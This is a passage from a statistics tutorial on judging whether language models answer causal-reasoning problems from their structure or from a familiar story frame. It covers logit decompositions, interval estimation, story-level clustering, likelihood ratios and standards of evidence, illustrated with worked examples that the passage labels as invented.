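| A | 95% (93 to 96) | 27% (24 to 30) | 0.97 (0.80 to 1.15) | 1.97 (1.79 to 2.15) |
| B | 96% (94 to 97) | 81% (78 to 84) | 2.31 (2.12 to 2.51) | 0.86 (0.67 to 1.06) |
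| C | 74% (71 to 77) | 72% (69 to 75) | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.11) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) |

If c is the accuracy on congruent items and i the accuracy on conflict items, then logit c = w_s + w_f and logit i = w_s − w_f. Adding and subtracting these gives

w_s = (logit c + logit i) / 2

w_f = (logit c − logit i) / 2

For model A, logit c is 2.94 and logit i is −0.99, so half their sum is 0.97 and half their difference is 1.97. According to the plan, A mainly follows the frame, B uses the structure but also responds to the frame, and the frame has no material effect on C.

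A and C use the structure about equally. It moves each of them towards the right answer by about 1 in log-odds, which alone would give 73% accuracy. For A, the story adds about 2 on congruent items and subtracts about 2 on conflict items, so A makes 40 errors on congruent items and 584 on conflict items. C makes 208 and 224 errors respectively, so it is often wrong, but its errors depend little on the story.

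B is more accurate than C even on conflict items, because its structure weight is more than twice C's and outweighs the influence of the story. But 152 of B's 184 errors are on conflict items. B is the better choice when accuracy matters most, and C is better when errors must not favour the expected answer.

These formulas assume that the model has no general tendency to say "yes". If it does, the researcher should convert the percentage in each of the four cells to a logit before averaging.

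The claim that A and C use the structure equally also depends on the additive formula. Psychologists often use a different one, the *process dissociation procedure*, which assumes that a person works out the answer on a share k of items and otherwise follows a habit. The share k = c + i − 1 is 22% for A and 46% for C. On the remaining items, A follows the story 94% of the time and C 52%, which is close to guessing. By this formula, C uses the structure about twice as often as A. Both formulas fit the two accuracies perfectly, so choosing between them requires more data, such as repeated runs of the same item. The habit is also hard to estimate. In simulations based on a test of people's automatic associations, *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* reports correlations between true and recovered values of about 0.8 for the controlled part but less than 0.5 for the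 automatic part.

A large frame weight also doesn't show how the story affects the model's answers. The story might change how the model weighs the numbers, or it might only lower the model's threshold for saying "yes". *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* shows that human studies that cross logic with belief have the same problem, because a change in the strength of the evidence and a change in the threshold for saying "yes" can each explain the same data.

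When answer probabilities are available, a researcher can measure the influence of prior expectations more directly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much of a model's earlier preference between two answers remained after it saw evidence. Across nine models, the share was between 0.20 and 0.65, so a model that favoured the familiar answer by 2 in log-odds would carry over between 0.4 and 1.3.

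### How far to trust the intervals

The intervals for the accuracies use Wilson's formula, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend over the usual one for small tests. In their simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. It also shrinks to nothing when a model gets every item right. The intervals for the weights in the table come from the standard error

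½ · √[1 / (n·c·(1 − c)) + 1 / (n·i·(1 − i))]

with n = 800, which gives 0.09 for model A. In smaller studies it is better to simulate. Bowyer and colleagues draw many plausible values for each accuracy, given the counts of right and wrong answers, and calculate the quantity of interest from each pair. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Both methods, used this way, treat the items as independent, but each story has 20 congruent items. If answers within a story correlate at 0.1, the variance of each accuracy grows by a factor of about 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the intervals become 1.7 times as wide. The interval for C's frame weight is then −0.14 to 0.24, just within the bound. With a correlation of 0.2, it is −0.19 to 0.29, and the verdict becomes "neither account is preferred". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026),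 who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

The remedy is to resample whole stories instead of single items, or to fit a model that treats stories and number sets as samples from larger populations. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* justifies this for syllogisms by noting that researchers usually want to draw conclusions about all syllogisms, not only the ones they tested. The model can also give each story its own frame weight, which would show whether a few stories produce most of the effect.

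Averaging over unlike items causes a different problem, which more data won't fix. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give a medical example in which a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 for every patient. Because the patients' initial odds vary enormously, the treatment seems to multiply the odds by only about 1.6 when the results are averaged. This gap arises even without confounding, since the logistic curve flattens near 0% and 100% and patients near either end contribute little to the average difference.

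Pooling items of different difficulty also distorts the estimated weights. Suppose half the items are easy, with a structure weight of 5, and half are hard, with a structure weight of 1. The frame weight is 2 throughout. The pooled accuracies are then 97.6% and 61.1%, and the formulas give a frame weight of 1.62 and a structure weight of 2.07, whereas the true averages are 2 and 3. Researchers should therefore estimate the weights separately for items of similar difficulty.

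Percentages can also mislead. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 2, reversing the structure lowered "yes" answers to the medicine story from 95% to 73%. In the invented-word story, which has no frame effect, it would lower them from 73% to 27%. The structure appears to have about half as much effect in the familiar story, but the change in log-odds is 2 in both. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, discuss a similar dispute about people. Beliefs seemed to affect how well people could tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but the difference may have come from an unsuitable linear analysis.

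### What paraphrases and reasoning could change

Changing a story from fumes to medicine moves the log-odds of "yes" by 3.9 for A and 1.7 for B. Suppose the fumes-like stories are longer on average, and paraphrases that only lengthen a medicine story lower the log-odds by 1.5. Length would then explain almost all of B's shift, and the researchers should withdraw the claim that B responds to what the story suggests. It would still leave 2.4 of A's shift unexplained.

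Paraphrases can show where C's errors come from. If C miscalculates with certain numbers, it will get the same problems wrong in every wording. But if its errors depend on the wording, and it has an independent 73% chance of answering each version correctly, it will get all five versions right for only 21% of problems. In that case, C would fail to be stable despite having no material frame weight.

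The invented results after written reasoning are as follows:

| Model | Congruent items | Conflict items | Structure weight | Frame weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 95% | 3.21 | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) |
| B | 97% | 82% | 2.50 | 0.98 (0.76 to 1.20) |
| C | 90% | 89% | 2.14 | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.21) |

The verdict on A now applies only to one-word answers. When it reasons, A clearly uses the structure, but the items have become so easy for it that the interval for the frame weight includes values on both sides of the bound. The researchers would need harder problems to find out whether the story still has some influence. B hardly improves, so they have no evidence of an unused ability and should read its working to see where the story affects its reasoning. A is now more accurate than B on conflict items, whereas B was more accurate with one-word answers. C makes fewer mistakes and still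 shows no material frame effect, so it is the best candidate for stable causal abstraction.

### One likelihood ratio

The researchers calculate the likelihood ratio between the two accounts from C's one-word answers to 40 conflict items, one chosen at random from each story. C gets 29 right and 11 wrong.

Each account needs a definite prediction, fixed beforehand. In the pilot, C got 75% of the invented-word items right, so the researchers assume that it slips on a quarter of items. A model that computes from the structure and slips this often will get 75% of conflict items right, while one that follows the story and slips as often will get 25% right. The ratio is

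(0.75 / 0.25)²⁹ × (0.25 / 0.75)¹¹ = 3¹⁸ ≈ 387 million

in favour of the structure. Nobody should be that certain, because a fault in the items or the scoring is far more likely than one in 387 million. The ratio is also sensitive to the predictions. If the frame account had allowed for stories with a weak pull and predicted 45%, the ratio would be about 460.

A third account does much better. Suppose the structure does most of the work but the frame has a small influence, so that C should get 70% of conflict items right. The ratio between 75% and 70% is

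(0.75 / 0.70)²⁹ × (0.25 / 0.30)¹¹ ≈ 1.0

The 40 answers almost rule out pure frame-following, but they don't favour either of these two accounts over the other. If the true figure were 75%, reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take nearly 500 independent conflict items on average.

### How much evidence each claim needs

| Claim | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| "This answer depended on the frame" | Over repeated runs, the answer to one problem changes between two frames by more than it changes between paraphrases of either |
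| "This model relies on frames in this domain" | Many new stories on both sides, combined with both causal structures, shift the answers in the predicted direction by more than paraphrases do |
| "It uses a stable causal model within this range" | The frame weight stays within a bound set beforehand, the answers follow changes to arrows, numbers and question, and errors don't depend on wording, throughout the range claimed |
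| The same claim beyond that range | New results from the wider range, or tested reasons why the differences don't matter |

The first claim needs little evidence. If a model answers "yes" in 19 of 20 runs with the medicine story, 5 of 20 with the fumes story, and 18 to 20 of 20 with each paraphrase of the medicine story, its answer depended on the frame. This doesn't show how often answers depend on the frame.

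Model A meets the second standard for one-word answers to problems with one confounder. Model C doesn't yet meet the third, even for the kind of problem in the study. Every item had the same causal graph and the same type of question, so a memorised formula could have produced the results. The researchers can say that these stories had no material effect on C's answers. To say that C uses a stable causal model, they would also have to test it on problems with reversed arrows, observational questions and added variables. Tests on the network's internal states could strengthen the claim but can't replace tests on those problems.

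The last claim needs its own evidence, because "C computes the answer" and "C computes the answer when there are three variables" fit all 1,600 items equally well. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends comparing the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period whenever someone extends a result. If a hospital buys a product built on model B, all five may differ from the study. Even matching them may not be enough to combine two sound results. Suppose a second study finds that doctors catch 90% of wrong answers on average. More than a tenth of B's errors could still reach patients, because 83% of those errors agree with what the story suggests, and doctors who share that expectation may miss more of them. Testing the product together with the doctors, on the hospital's own cases, would avoid this problem.

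At every level, "neither account is preferred" is a valid result when an interval crosses the bound, a control fails, the items are faulty, or the likelihood ratio between the remaining accounts is close to 1. Reynolds similarly separates claims that evidence has defeated from claims that are unresolved because evidence is missing or imprecise. A researcher who reports an unresolved claim should say which result would settle it.

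### Common errors in judging a published claim

- Taking high accuracy as evidence that the model used the structure, without checking how many items were conflict items.
- Taking any change after an edit as an effect of the frame, when a paraphrase might have changed as many answers or the edit might have damaged the question.
- Reading "no significant effect" as "no effect".
- Counting items when the claim is about stories. A thousand items built from three stories are a sample of three.
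- Comparing gaps in percentage points between models with very different accuracy.
- Accepting agreement between several models or prompts without asking how many others the researchers tried.
- Applying a result for one-word answers to a model that reasons first, or a result for one version to its successor.
- Treating evidence against one account as proof of the other.
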